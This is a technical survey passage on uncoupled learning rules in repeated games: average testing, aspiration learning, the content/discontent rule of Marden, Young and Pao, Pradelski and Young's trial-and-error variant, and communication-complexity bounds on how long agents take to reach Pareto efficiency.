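Arieli and Babichenko give two examples to show why the blocks are necessary. The first has payoffs up to 3, but dividing them all by 3 would change nothing.

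| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays T | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Suppose $k=1$ and both averages are about 1.5. At (T, L), agent 1 gets 2 and stays, while agent 2 gets 0 and draws until it gets R. At (T, R), agent 2 gets 2 and stays, while agent 1 draws until it gets B. The agents move in the same way from (B, R) to (B, L) and back to (T, L). They spend an average of two rounds in each cell, so each agent averages $(2+0+3+1)/4 = 1.5$, which keeps the cycle going. If they alternated between (B, L) and (B, R), they would average 2 each.

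They can't find this improvement because no single cell gives both of them more than 1.5. With blocks of two rounds, agent 1 can draw the list B, B while agent 2 draws L, R. These lists give each agent an average of 2, so both repeat them until their own averages have nearly reached 2. In general, a block of $k$ rounds can mix payoffs in steps of $1/k$. Once $k$ is at least $1/\varepsilon$, the steps along the efficient boundary are so small that, for any pair of averages clearly below the boundary, some pair of lists gives both agents more.

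In the second example, a better cell exists, but the agents can't reach it. The game is a variant of the 3-by-3 game that Hart and Mas-Colell used against rules with one round of recall.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays T | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays M | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Outside (T, L), one agent always gets 1 and the other gets 0, so exactly one of them draws again. The agents never move from there to (T, L), because either agent 1 would have to switch to T while agent 2 played L, or agent 2 would have to switch to L while agent 1 played T. Agent 1 is satisfied in the rest of column L and agent 2 is satisfied in the rest of row T, so neither switch happens. After each draw the agents swap roles with probability 1/3, so each gets 1 in half the rounds and their averages converge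 to (1/2, 1/2).

Two-round blocks are enough to escape this trap. Agent 1 may be playing M, M when agent 2 draws L, R, which gives each of them 1/2. If their averages are also 1/2, neither is satisfied, so both draw new blocks at the same time. With probability 1/81, agent 1 draws T, T and agent 2 draws L, L, and both get 3/4.

The general proof that long blocks remove such traps is geometric. Let $z$ be the pair of payoffs that the agents must beat. Exactly one agent is satisfied at any time in a trap, so no pair of lists in it can give both agents payoffs above $z$ or both payoffs below it. Arieli and Babichenko show that every trap must contain at least two constant lists for each agent, meaning lists that repeat one action. While agent 1 plays a constant list, agent 2 can produce fine mixtures of the payoffs in that row, and with long blocks these mixtures nearly fill a polygon. Some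 of them would lie above $z$ for both agents, or below it for both, unless $z$ is very close to a corner of the polygon. Each corner is one of the game's original payoff pairs. The same argument applied to agent 1's other constant list shows that $z$ must also be close to another payoff pair. But the two pairs are at least $\delta$ apart, and once $k$ exceeds $8/(\alpha\delta)$, $z$ can't be close enough to both. The angle matters because $z$ can lie farther from a narrow corner. If each agent has only two actions, there are no such traps at any block length, and only the condition $k > 1/\varepsilon$ remains.

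### Why the averages converge

No agent stays satisfied forever, because its average eventually catches up with any payoff it keeps repeating. Every agent therefore draws new lists infinitely often. Some of these draws produce the list that repeats only the agent's safest action, which yields at least its guarantee $v_i$ whatever the other agent does. If its average is below $v_i-\varepsilon$, the agent keeps this list until the average has recovered.

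For the average to fall well below that level after $n$ blocks, the agent would have to miss its safest list in a number of draws proportional to $n$. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with $n$, so these probabilities have a finite sum over all $n$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, such falls happen only finitely often. This step doesn't depend on how the other agent behaves, so an average tester gets close to its guarantee against any opponent.

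Suppose both averages are above this floor but well short of efficiency. Some pair of lists pays both agents more than their averages plus the margin, and since there are no traps, the agents have a positive chance of reaching such a pair. Both then repeat their lists, and the pair of averages moves in a straight line toward the new payoffs until one agent's average is within $\varepsilon$ of its new payoff. A few such improvements bring the averages close to the boundary, and they eventually stay there by the argument about exponentially unlikely bad luck.

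### Earlier and later work on aspirations

In Bendor and colleagues' model, aspirations stay fixed during play but must equal the average payoffs they produce. Any efficient and individually rational joint action can then be stable, so the outcome may depend on where the agents start.

In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), each agent updates its aspiration after every round to a weighted average of the old value and the latest payoff, occasionally with a small random shock. An agent whose payoff falls short of its aspiration switches actions with a probability that grows with the shortfall. In the prisoner's dilemma and some other two-by-two games, both agents cooperate most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and shocks are rare. One step of the proof relied on a false assumption. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) identified the error and repaired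 the proof in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*. Average testing needs no shocks, because its margin eventually makes every agent search again.

In 2003, Stimpson and Goodrich extended the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to a version of the prisoner's dilemma with any number of agents and actions. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, analysed the resulting algorithm in a much wider class of games. Aspirations start high and sink toward the payoffs received, and the agents stop at the first joint action that satisfies all of them. If aspirations sink slowly, the agents will probably find a nearly efficient outcome before a worse one becomes acceptable. With $n$ agents, $m$ actions each and payoffs from 0 to 1, the chance of ending within $\varepsilon$ of efficiency is at least $q$ if the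 latest payoff has a weight of at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\ln(1-1/m^n)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

This simple form holds in games where an efficient outcome stays within reach throughout the search. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $q = 0.95$ and two actions, the limit is about 0.5 per cent with two agents and 0.0016 per cent with ten. Crandall and Goodrich call this limit pessimistic for many games, and their later experiments support them. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (2008), pairs of agents with a weight of 1 per cent converged within about 100 rounds in all 50 random games with five actions each. Q-learning and two other standard methods hadn't converged after 15,000 rounds.

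Unlike average testers, which can use blocks to take turns, these agents can only settle on single joint actions. In one game where taking turns would give each agent 50, they averaged about 33. The same experiments included a game with a trap like the one in the 3-by-3 example. In that game, agents that started with the highest possible aspirations still missed the best outcome in 3 of 50 runs, because their aspirations fell too far before they found it.

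An opponent can also exploit an agent whose aspiration gives less weight to older payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich call one such method pumping. The opponent lets the agent earn a few good payoffs, waits for its aspiration to rise, and then exploits the search that follows. Reducing the weight of older payoffs more slowly limits the loss, but it doesn't guarantee security in every game.

### Speed, ties and a third agent

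The theorem gives no useful bound on time. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that play single rounds reach mutual cooperation within about ten rounds. But with a margin of 0.01, the theorem requires blocks of more than 100 rounds, so each agent has over $10^{30}$ lists to draw from. If both draw at random, the probability that both cooperate throughout the block is below $10^{-60}$. Lists with a few defections would also improve on a fairly high average, but they are extremely rare too. If there are $|S|$ pairs of lists, the proof shows only that the agents find an improvement within $|S|$ blocks with probability at least $|S|^{-|S|}$.

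Games with near-ties need even longer blocks. The 3-by-3 example isn't generic, because several cells have the same payoffs. Small changes to the payoffs would make it generic without removing the trap for single rounds. But if two of the payoff pairs are then only 0.01 apart, the theorem requires blocks of more than 760 rounds, and longer ones if some angle is small. Payoffs of 0 and 1 allow only four different pairs, so any such game with more than four joint actions has exact ties, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

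Average testing can fail with three agents. Arieli and Babichenko construct a game in which three of the possible payoffs are (4, 4, 0), (0, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 4), and one joint action pays 3 to everyone. When the agents reach (4, 4, 0), the first two are satisfied and nothing the third does can affect them, so the game is not interdependent. The first two stay until one of their averages gets close to 4. The search that follows ends at another outcome that pays two agents 4 and the third nothing, and the process repeats. The averages keep returning to points far from efficiency, even with longer blocks or small changes to the payoffs.

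Crandall and Goodrich call this kind of lock-in collusion, although the agents don't know about each other. They generated random games to see how often collusion and traps leave the algorithm with no suitable starting aspirations. With three agents and two actions each, this happened in 2.6 per cent of games with only two different payoff values and in 0.4 per cent of games with ten. With four or more actions they found no such game. These figures assume that the agents start from the right aspirations, so they may understate how often they fail in practice.

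The journal version of the theorem, *Average testing and Pareto efficiency* (2012), is still limited to two agents. Chasparis and colleagues prove a result for any number of agents with slowly moving aspirations, but only for coordination games, where every agent prefers some set of outcomes to all the others. Under further conditions on the payoffs, the agents spend nearly all their time in that set. In a simulation, six agents in a circle chose which neighbours to link to, gaining 1 for each agent that could reach them through the network and losing 1/8 per link. They settled on a ring with one link each, the best network for all six. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) proves a similar result for a different learning rule, also for coordination games. The prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game in this sense, because each agent does best by defecting alone.

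## The content and discontent rule of Marden, Young and Pao

The completely uncoupled rule of Marden and colleagues works for any number of agents in any interdependent game. If the agents experiment rarely enough, it keeps them at the joint action with the highest total payoff almost all of the time. Average testing covers only two agents, and the aspiration rules for larger groups work only in special kinds of games.

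### The rule

Each agent keeps track of a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. All agents use the same experimentation rate $\varepsilon$ and the same constant $c$, which is at least the number of agents $n$.

A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$ and otherwise tries one of its other actions at random. If it plays the benchmark action and receives exactly the benchmark payoff, nothing changes. If the action or the payoff is different, the new pair becomes its benchmark. The agent then stays content with probability

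$$\varepsilon^{1-u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff it has just received, and otherwise turns discontent.

A discontent agent picks one of its actions uniformly at random. With probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the payoff it receives, it becomes content and takes that action and payoff as its new benchmarks. Otherwise it stays discontent and picks again in the next round. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it becomes content with probability 0.79 after a payoff of 0.95, 0.40 after a payoff of 0.8, and 0.04 after a payoff of 0.3.

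As in Young's trial-and-error rule, the benchmark payoff lets an agent notice when another agent has changed its action. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, even a rise in payoff usually makes a content agent discontent. This reaction matters because an agent that always held on to its gains would keep defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Discontent agents search at random, which ensures that every joint action comes up, including those that no agent would reach by improving its own payoff.

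The exponent $c$ makes experiments rare, so a group that has settled stays settled for a long time. If experiments were too frequent compared with acceptances, the group would spend most of its time searching. Setting $c$ to at least $n$ rules this out in every game, but the agents must be told an upper bound on their number.

### How separate decisions add up to welfare

The agents can maximise a sum that none of them can compute because they accept payoffs independently. Suppose all of them are discontent and happen to play the joint action $a$. The probability that they all accept it at once is the product of their individual probabilities:

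$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{1-u_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}.$$

Multiplying powers of $\varepsilon$ adds their exponents, so the sum of payoffs $W(a)$ appears in the exponent without the agents exchanging any numbers. Agents can also accept one after another while the others happen to repeat their actions, which gives the same power of $\varepsilon$.

In the prisoner's dilemma at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, if two discontent agents both cooperate, the probability that both accept the outcome is 0.16. It falls to 0.025 if only one defects, because the defector is likely to accept but the cooperator isn't, and to 0.0016 if both defect. The agents try each joint action equally often during the search, so they are about 100 times as likely to both accept mutual cooperation in the same round as mutual defection.

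Experiments disrupt every settled joint action about equally often, so the rule doesn't make the group leave mutual defection sooner than mutual cooperation. It favours good outcomes only by making the group more likely to settle on them.

### The proof by counting resistance

Marden and colleagues proved that, in an interdependent game, a state is stochastically stable exactly when its joint action maximises welfare, every agent is content, and each agent's benchmark payoff equals its payoff from that joint action. If several joint actions tie for the highest welfare, all of them are stable. The theorem doesn't require generic payoffs, so the game may have other ties too.

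The proof starts with $\varepsilon = 0$, where content agents never experiment and discontent agents never settle. Any joint action can last forever if everyone is content with it and the benchmarks match. The search can also last forever if everyone is discontent. But a mixture of content and discontent agents can't last. The discontent agents try every combination of their actions, and by interdependence some combination changes a content agent's payoff. That agent becomes discontent and joins the search, and this repeats until nobody is content.

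When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the group can move between these lasting states. The probability of each move shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the exponent is called the move's resistance.

- Leaving a settled joint action for the search has resistance $c$. It takes one experiment, and the spread of discontent adds nothing.
- Settling on joint action $a$ from the search has resistance $n - W(a)$.
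- Moving from one settled joint action to another without a general search has resistance of at least $c$, because this also takes an experiment.

To compare states, we take each one in turn as the root and draw one arrow out of every other state, so that the arrows always lead to the root. The root's stochastic potential is the smallest possible total resistance of these arrows. Young proved in 1993 that the stochastically stable states are the ones with the lowest potential.

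Let $|A|$ be the number of joint actions. For a settled joint action $a$, the cheapest drawing sends every other joint action to the search, at a cost of $c$ each, and sends the search to $a$. A direct arrow between two joint actions would cost at least as much. The potential is therefore

$$c\,(|A|-1) + n - W(a).$$

Only the last term depends on $a$, so the joint action with the highest welfare has the lowest potential. If the search is the root, the total is $c\,|A|$, which is larger because $c \ge n$. In the prisoner's dilemma with $c = 2$, the results are as follows.

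| State | Resistance of settling there | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Either lone defection | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Mutual defection | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Both agents discontent | – | 8 |

Mutual cooperation is the only stochastically stable outcome, although either agent could gain 0.15 by defecting. The other agent's discontent soon eliminates that gain, as it does under average testing.

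### Selecting the best equilibrium instead

*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) uses a rule with most of the same components, but it leads to a different outcome. Besides being content or discontent, agents can be hopeful or watchful, as in Young's trial-and-error rule, so a single low payoff doesn't make them discontent. A content agent experiments with probability $\varepsilon$ and adopts a better action with a probability that grows with the gain in payoff.

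Under this rule, how hard an outcome is to leave matters more than how hard it is to reach. At a pure Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by experimenting once, so leaving takes two experiments and has a resistance of 2. Anywhere else, some agent can experiment once and keep its gain, which has a resistance below 1.5. Pradelski and Young choose the acceptance probabilities so that settling from a general search never has a resistance above 0.5. Welfare therefore has too little effect to outweigh stability, and it only affects which equilibrium is selected.

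In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that tries defecting against a cooperator can keep its gain, so this rule leads to mutual defection. The rule does better than many others in games with several equilibria. Pradelski and Young give the example of a coordination game with two equilibria, where each agent's payoff is 40 in the first and 50 in the second. The first is safer for an agent that doubts what the other agent will do, and many learning processes end up there, but their rule selects the second.

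If a game has no pure equilibrium, their rule maximises a weighted difference between welfare and the largest gain that any single agent could make by deviating. One of their examples compares an outcome with a welfare of 60 and a possible gain of 10 to one with a welfare of 47 and a possible gain of 6. The rule selects the first unless the gain has more than 3.25 times the weight of welfare. The rules in the follow-up, *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025), favour outcomes where every agent gets the maximum payoff of 1, and select the best equilibrium only if no such outcome exists.

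Yang and Wu select for fairness in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025). Their agents hold beliefs about how the others play, act on those beliefs, and reject beliefs that don't fit the actions they observe. Agents with low payoffs explore more. In the long run, the agents play approximate Nash equilibria at which the worst-off agent gets as much as possible. Each agent can also transform its payoffs in its own way before deciding how much to explore. If one agent's transformed payoffs are always the lowest, the group ends up at that agent's favourite equilibrium.

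The rule of Marden and colleagues maximises a sum because everybody must agree before the group settles, so the resistances of all agents add up. The rule of Yang and Wu maximises a minimum because a single agent can make the group leave, and the unhappiest one is the most likely to do so. But since Yang and Wu's agents choose only among approximate equilibria, they too would defect in the prisoner's dilemma if the tolerance were small. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves the same kind of result for Markov games, in which the agents' actions also change the situation they face next.

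### When satisfaction is all an agent sees

An agent whose only feedback is a single bit can follow the rule of Marden, Young and Pao by treating that bit as its payoff. The theorem requires payoffs below 1, so a bit of 1 can count as a payoff of 0.9. Whether the remaining condition, interdependence, holds depends on the satisfaction threshold.

With a threshold of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's action always decides the other's bit, so the game is interdependent. The only stochastically stable outcome is the one that satisfies both agents, mutual cooperation. With a threshold of 0.2, nobody can change anybody's bit, and the theorem doesn't apply. It doesn't apply at 0.9 either, because a cooperating agent is dissatisfied whatever the other does.

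In the three-agent ring, where each agent rewards or punishes the next, any group smaller than the whole ring includes an agent whose neighbour is outside the group. That agent can change the neighbour's bit, so the ring is interdependent. By the theorem, the rule selects the joint action that satisfies the most agents, which is every agent rewarding the next. This holds for a ring of any size, including the odd-sized rings where switching after every punishment nearly always fails.

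Pradelski and Young's rule also selects universal reward in the ring, because every joint action there is an equilibrium and the rule picks the one with the highest welfare. The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.5, where agents that follow the rule defect if they see their payoffs as numbers but cooperate if they see only a bit.

If a 1 counts as exactly 1, an agent always accepts it, and the proof has to change. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the rule approaches one that repeats an action after a 1 and picks at random after a 0. With two actions, this limiting rule is the random switching that takes three agents from a single harmful press to universal reward in 58 rounds on average. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, with $c = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, three agents that have settled on the wrong joint action wait about 333,000 rounds for the next experiment.

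In the two games where matching on either X or Y satisfies both agents, a fixed threshold still leaves them at the worse match about half the time.

A random bit causes a different problem. If an agent is satisfied with a probability equal to its payoff, its bit changes even when nobody has moved, but under the rule every change counts as a sign that somebody has. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for interdependent games in which random disturbances affect the agents. The disturbances must be independent from round to round, follow the same distribution in every round, and take finitely many values.

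### When some agents can't affect others

Interdependence is a mild condition in one sense. Pradelski and Young point out that every game without payoff ties meets it, and so do many games with ties. In city traffic, most drivers don't affect each other on a given day, but any group of drivers can switch to a road that somebody else is using. Even so, Kiremitci and Sayin left the rules without communication out of their simulations, on the ground that a randomly drawn game need not meet the structural assumptions of those rules. (If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, the game is interdependent with probability 1.)

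The interdependence condition fails if agents 1 and 2 play one prisoner's dilemma while agents 3 and 4 play another. Discontent in one pair never reaches the other, so the theorem doesn't cover the group of four. But each pair plays an interdependent game of its own, so the theorem applies to each separately. Both pairs cooperate nearly all the time, which is also best for the group.

The harm comes when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose agents 1 and 2 receive only a quarter of their usual payoffs unless agents 3 and 4 both defect. The group does best if 3 and 4 defect and 1 and 2 cooperate, for a total welfare of $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. If 3 and 4 do anything else, the total is at most $1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0$. But 1 and 2 can't affect the payoffs of 3 and 4, so 3 and 4 behave as if they were alone and cooperate nearly all the time. Agents 1 and 2 can't restart the other pair's search, even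 if they become discontent.

Marden and colleagues show the same failure with two agents. The first gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever the second does. The second gets 3/4 if both play B, 1/4 if both play A, and nothing otherwise. Both playing B would give a total of 1, but in the stochastically stable outcome both play A, for a total of 3/4. The second agent's payoff depends heavily on the first agent's choice, but its dissatisfaction can't influence that choice.

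### Sending moods as messages

In 2013, Menon and Baras used communication to make up for this missing influence. After each round, each agent sends its mood, a single bit, to its neighbours in a communication graph, whose links can be one-way. A content agent that learns that a neighbour is discontent nearly always becomes discontent too, even if its own payoff hasn't changed.

Menon and Baras combine the communication graph with an interaction graph, which has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can always change the second's payoff by changing its own action. The combined graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from every agent to every other. Discontent can then spread to the whole group through messages or payoffs, and the proof needs interdependence only for this. Either graph is enough on its own if it is strongly connected, so when messages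 can reach everyone, the payoffs don't have to meet any condition. Menon and Baras also let the experimentation rate fall over time. If it falls slowly enough, the probability that the agents play a joint action with the highest welfare approaches 1.

In the example with two pairs, the members of each pair already influence each other, so a link in each direction between agents 1 and 3 is enough. When agent 1 is discontent, it tells agent 3, which starts acting at random and makes agent 4 discontent. All four then search together and settle on the joint action with the highest total payoff. Agents 1 and 2 get 0.8 each instead of 0.2. Agents 3 and 4 drop from 0.8 each to 0.3, so they would do better to ignore the messages.

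Linking the pairs also makes experiments less frequent. Two agents can use $c = 2$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a settled pair then goes 5,000 rounds between experiments on average. If $c$ must be at least the number of agents, a linked group of four needs $c = 4$ and averages about 25 million rounds between experiments. This delay would bring no benefit if the two pairs don't affect each other.

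### One agent that breaks the rule

The theorem assumes that everyone follows the same rule. Shah and Marden study what happens if one agent doesn't. If that agent always acts at random, it keeps disturbing the others, and they are all discontent in every stochastically stable state. Every joint action then comes up equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers welfare from 1.6 to 1.15 on average.

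An agent that always plays the same action can do damage even if the action is part of the best outcome. If agent 1 always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 gets 0.8 for cooperating and 0.95 for defecting, so it settles on defection. With three agents, a stubborn agent can also break the interdependence of the other two. Shah and Marden give an example in which agent 3's fixed action leaves agent 1 with a payoff that no longer depends on agent 2. Agent 1 then chooses its own favourite action, and agents 1 and 2 get 0.2 in total instead of 0.9. Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule can withstand a single random or stubborn agent in every interdependent game.

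A selfish agent can exploit the rule by choosing a larger $b$ than the others. Shah and Marden write the acceptance probability as $\varepsilon^{b(1-u_i)}$, where $b$ is at most 1. An agent with a larger $b$ is less likely to accept a payoff below 1, and its payoff counts for more in the sum that the group maximises. In the running example, if agent 1 uses $b = 1$ and agent 2 uses $b = 0.25$, agent 1's weight is four times agent 2's. Agent 1's lone defection maximises the weighted sum once this ratio exceeds about 3.7.

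Agents can block this trick by using $b = 1$ themselves. But Shah and Marden also construct a rule that works whatever value of $b$ the others use. An agent that follows this rule never experiments while content, but it sometimes becomes discontent without any outside cause, and the lower its payoff, the more likely this is. This sends the whole group back to searching. The only stochastically stable outcomes are those that give this agent its highest possible payoff, so in the prisoner's dilemma it gets 0.95 and the other agent gets 0.25. Shah and Marden suggest that communication may be necessary for protection, since agents that see only their own payoffs can't detect a deviant.

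### No final settlement, and long waits

For any fixed $\varepsilon$, experiments continue forever, and each one can set off a new search that ends at a bad joint action. Letting $\varepsilon$ fall over time doesn't make play settle permanently either, because it must fall slowly enough for experiments to keep occurring. If they stopped, the agents could be stuck at a bad joint action. Pradelski and Young stress that their result, too, is about a high proportion of rounds and not about convergence.

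The share of time at the best outcome can also rise slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. How slowly depends on the gap in welfare between the best outcome and the next best, which is 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma. The ratio of time spent at a lone defection to time spent at mutual cooperation shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{0.4}$, while the wait between experiments grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $c = 2$, the approximate figures are as follows.

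| $\varepsilon$ | Share of time at mutual cooperation | Average rounds until a settled pair experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68% | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 50 million |

For a share of 99 per cent, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000002, and a pair that had settled on the wrong outcome would wait more than 100 billion rounds for its next experiment. A smaller gap in welfare would make the wait longer. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no time bound, which Kiremitci and colleagues list as a limitation of both rules, along with the rules' focus on sums of payoffs.

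Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms*, estimated how the time grows with the number of agents. In their game, each agent picks a radio channel and gets 1 if no one else is using it and 0 otherwise. There are at least as many channels as agents, so each agent can have its own. Even with three agents and three channels, Pradelski and Young's rule has 373,248 states. Gaveau and colleagues therefore grouped states with the same pattern of crowding and ignored the least likely moves. They checked this approximation against simulations with three, five and seven agents.

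Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, the average time until everyone first had a separate channel grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the share of time spent in that state fell exponentially. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, both the average time and the share of time away from the best state grew only as a power of the number of agents. With few agents, the two rules took about equally long. These are numerical patterns, not theorems, but Gaveau and colleagues compared the rules at equal rates of experimentation, so the difference doesn't come from the exponent $c$.

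Pradelski and Young's rule is faster partly because it reacts less to a brief clash. If an agent tries a channel that another agent is using, the occupant's payoff drops to 0. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, the occupant almost always turns discontent at once and starts jumping between channels, where it can disrupt a third agent. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, the occupant becomes watchful and waits one more round, by which time the intruder has usually left. The faster rule doesn't lead to a worse outcome in this game, because the best outcome is also an equilibrium.

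## The time it takes: Babichenko's lower bound for Pareto efficiency

In Gaveau and colleagues' channel game, the waiting time under Marden and colleagues' rule grew exponentially with the number of agents. A better rule can avoid this in some games, but Babichenko (2014), in *How long to Pareto efficiency?*, proves that uncoupled agents need, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents to reach an outcome that is both Pareto-efficient and individually rational. The result first appeared in a 2010 discussion paper with the same title. It is part of a body of research on how much information agents must exchange, whatever rule they follow.

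### Counting bits

Communication complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies problems in which several parties each hold a private input and want an answer that depends on all the inputs. The parties agree on a procedure in advance, and each can do unlimited computation. The communication complexity of a problem is the number of bits they must exchange, in the worst case, before they all know the answer.

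*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes uncoupled learning by treating each agent's own payoff table as its private input. An agent with two actions sends one bit per round to everyone who sees its action. Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in 2004 that a lower bound on the number of bits needed is therefore also a limit on learning, even for learning rules that nobody has invented yet.

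Many of these bounds start from a problem called disjointness. Two parties each hold a subset of the same list of $N$ items and want to know whether their subsets share an item. One party could send a yes or a no for each item, which takes $N$ bits, and essentially no shorter method works. There are $2^N$ cases in which the second party holds exactly the items that the first one lacks. Suppose two of these cases, $(A, \bar A)$ and $(B, \bar B)$, led to the same exchange of bits. Then the parties would also produce that exchange if the first held $A$ and the second $\bar B$, or if the first held $B$ and the second $\bar A$. In at least one of these mixed cases the subsets overlap, but the parties would conclude that they don't. So the $2^N$ cases need $2^N$ different exchanges, which takes at least $N$ bits.

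### Nash equilibrium is expensive, correlated equilibrium is cheap

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, turn disjointness into a game. Each of $n$ agents has two actions, and the $2^n$ joint actions are the items on the list. The payoffs of half the agents depend on a set $S_1$ of joint actions, and those of the other half on a set $S_2$. If the joint action is in a half's set, everyone in that half gets 2. Otherwise, two members of that half play matching pennies, where one gets 1 if their actions match and the other gets 1 if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, so a joint action is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when it is in both sets. Agents that find a pure equilibrium, or establish that there is none, have therefore solved disjointness for $2^n$ items, which means they must have exchanged about $2^n$ bits.

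For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour enlarge Jordan's ring game to $n$ agents. Only agent 2's payoffs vary from game to game. In equilibrium, agent 1 must play one of its actions with probability $1/(2-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of $2^{n-2}$ numbers that only agent 2 knows. Each number can take two values, which Hart and Mansour choose so that every combination of values has a different average. Agent 1 therefore needs $2^{n-2}$ bits from the others to find its own strategy.

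The agents can reach a correlated equilibrium with a number of bits that is only polynomial in $n$ and in the length of the payoffs, even though their payoff tables have $2^n$ entries. They all privately run the same algorithm, which produces a trial mixed strategy for every agent at each step. Each agent then broadcasts the average payoff it would get from the trial, so the agents never have to send their tables. The size of the tables therefore does not by itself explain the exponential bound. The journal version, *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010), reports the same contrast.

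The question remained open for approximate Nash equilibrium until 2016, when *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* proved the exponential bound mentioned earlier. The bound holds even if a small fixed share of the agents may play anything they like. For two agents with $N$ actions each, the number of bits is at least a power of $N$. Babichenko (2019), in *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)*, notes that the known arguments work only when ε is around one in a million, and often much smaller. These proofs therefore don't rule out faster methods for looser approximations.

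### Projects that both camps like

Hart and Mansour's method also shows why efficiency can be expensive. The following example adapts it and is not Babichenko's own construction.

There are $n$ agents with two actions each, divided into two equal camps, each with a leader. The actions of the other $n-2$ agents together pick one of $2^{n-2}$ projects, and each leader chooses whether to go ahead with it or call it off. Camp 1 likes the projects in a set $S_1$ and camp 2 likes those in a set $S_2$, and each camp knows only its own set. Everyone in a camp gets the same payoff.

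| | Each agent in camp 1 | Each agent in camp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders go ahead, both camps like the project | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both go ahead, only camp 1 likes it | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both go ahead, only camp 2 likes it | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both go ahead, neither camp likes it | 0 | 0 |
| At least one leader calls it off | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A leader can guarantee itself 0.3 by calling the project off. It can't guarantee more, because the other leader may do the same. Individual rationality therefore rules out every project that one of the camps dislikes. If some project appeals to both camps, it gives everyone 0.9, so calling off is inefficient and only a shared project is acceptable. If there is no shared project, calling off is the only individually rational outcome, and it is efficient because any project that goes ahead leaves one camp with less than 0.3. Once the agents know an acceptable outcome,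 they also know whether $S_1$ and $S_2$ overlap, so they have solved disjointness for $2^{n-2}$ items, which requires exchanging at least $2^{n-2}$ bits.

Taking turns doesn't help. Without a shared project, the two camps' payoffs never add up to more than 0.9 in a round, so if both average at least 0.3, neither can average more than 0.6. With a shared project, every efficient average gives both camps 0.9. Each agent could again work out from its own average whether the sets overlap.

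A group can't quickly check that an outcome is efficient either. It can check a pure Nash equilibrium with $n$ bits, because each agent only has to broadcast one bit indicating whether it could gain by changing its action. But calling the project off is efficient only if no project appeals to both camps, and the argument about complementary subsets shows that a proof that no such project exists would need $2^{n-2}$ bits, even if an outsider who knew every payoff supplied it.

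### From bits to rounds

If each of $n$ agents broadcasts one bit per round, the group exchanges $n$ bits per round, so the project game takes at least $2^{n-2}/n$ rounds. This bound still grows almost as fast as $2^n$. With 20 agents it is about 13,000 rounds, and with 40 agents it is 6.9 billion, or more than 200 years at one round per second. Agents that also see each other's actions exchange up to $2n$ bits per round, which at best halves these figures. An agent that sees only its own payoff can learn no more about the others' actions from it than it would by seeing them.

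A broadcast bit takes a scheme outside Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, but not outside this lower bound, which already lets the agents tell each other anything about their payoffs and counts every bit they send. The bound holds even if each agent knows its whole payoff table, has unlimited memory and reports honestly, so agents that learn their payoffs only by playing can't do better. Hart and Mansour make no assumptions about incentives, so their bounds don't depend on anyone having a reason to lie.

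Randomised procedures face the same obstacle. By a standard result, a randomised procedure for disjointness still needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the list, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. The constant is smaller, but the growth is still exponential. Hart and Mansour also extend their bounds to randomised procedures.

The bound also covers goals weaker than permanent convergence. Suppose some rule had the agents at an acceptable joint action in at least two thirds of the first $T$ rounds, on average. The agents could run the rule for $T$ rounds, pick one round at random and announce the joint action they played in it. That action would be acceptable with probability at least 2/3, so $T$ must be exponential as well. A guarantee of low regret or stochastic stability therefore can't take effect quickly in every large game.

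### Trying everything in order

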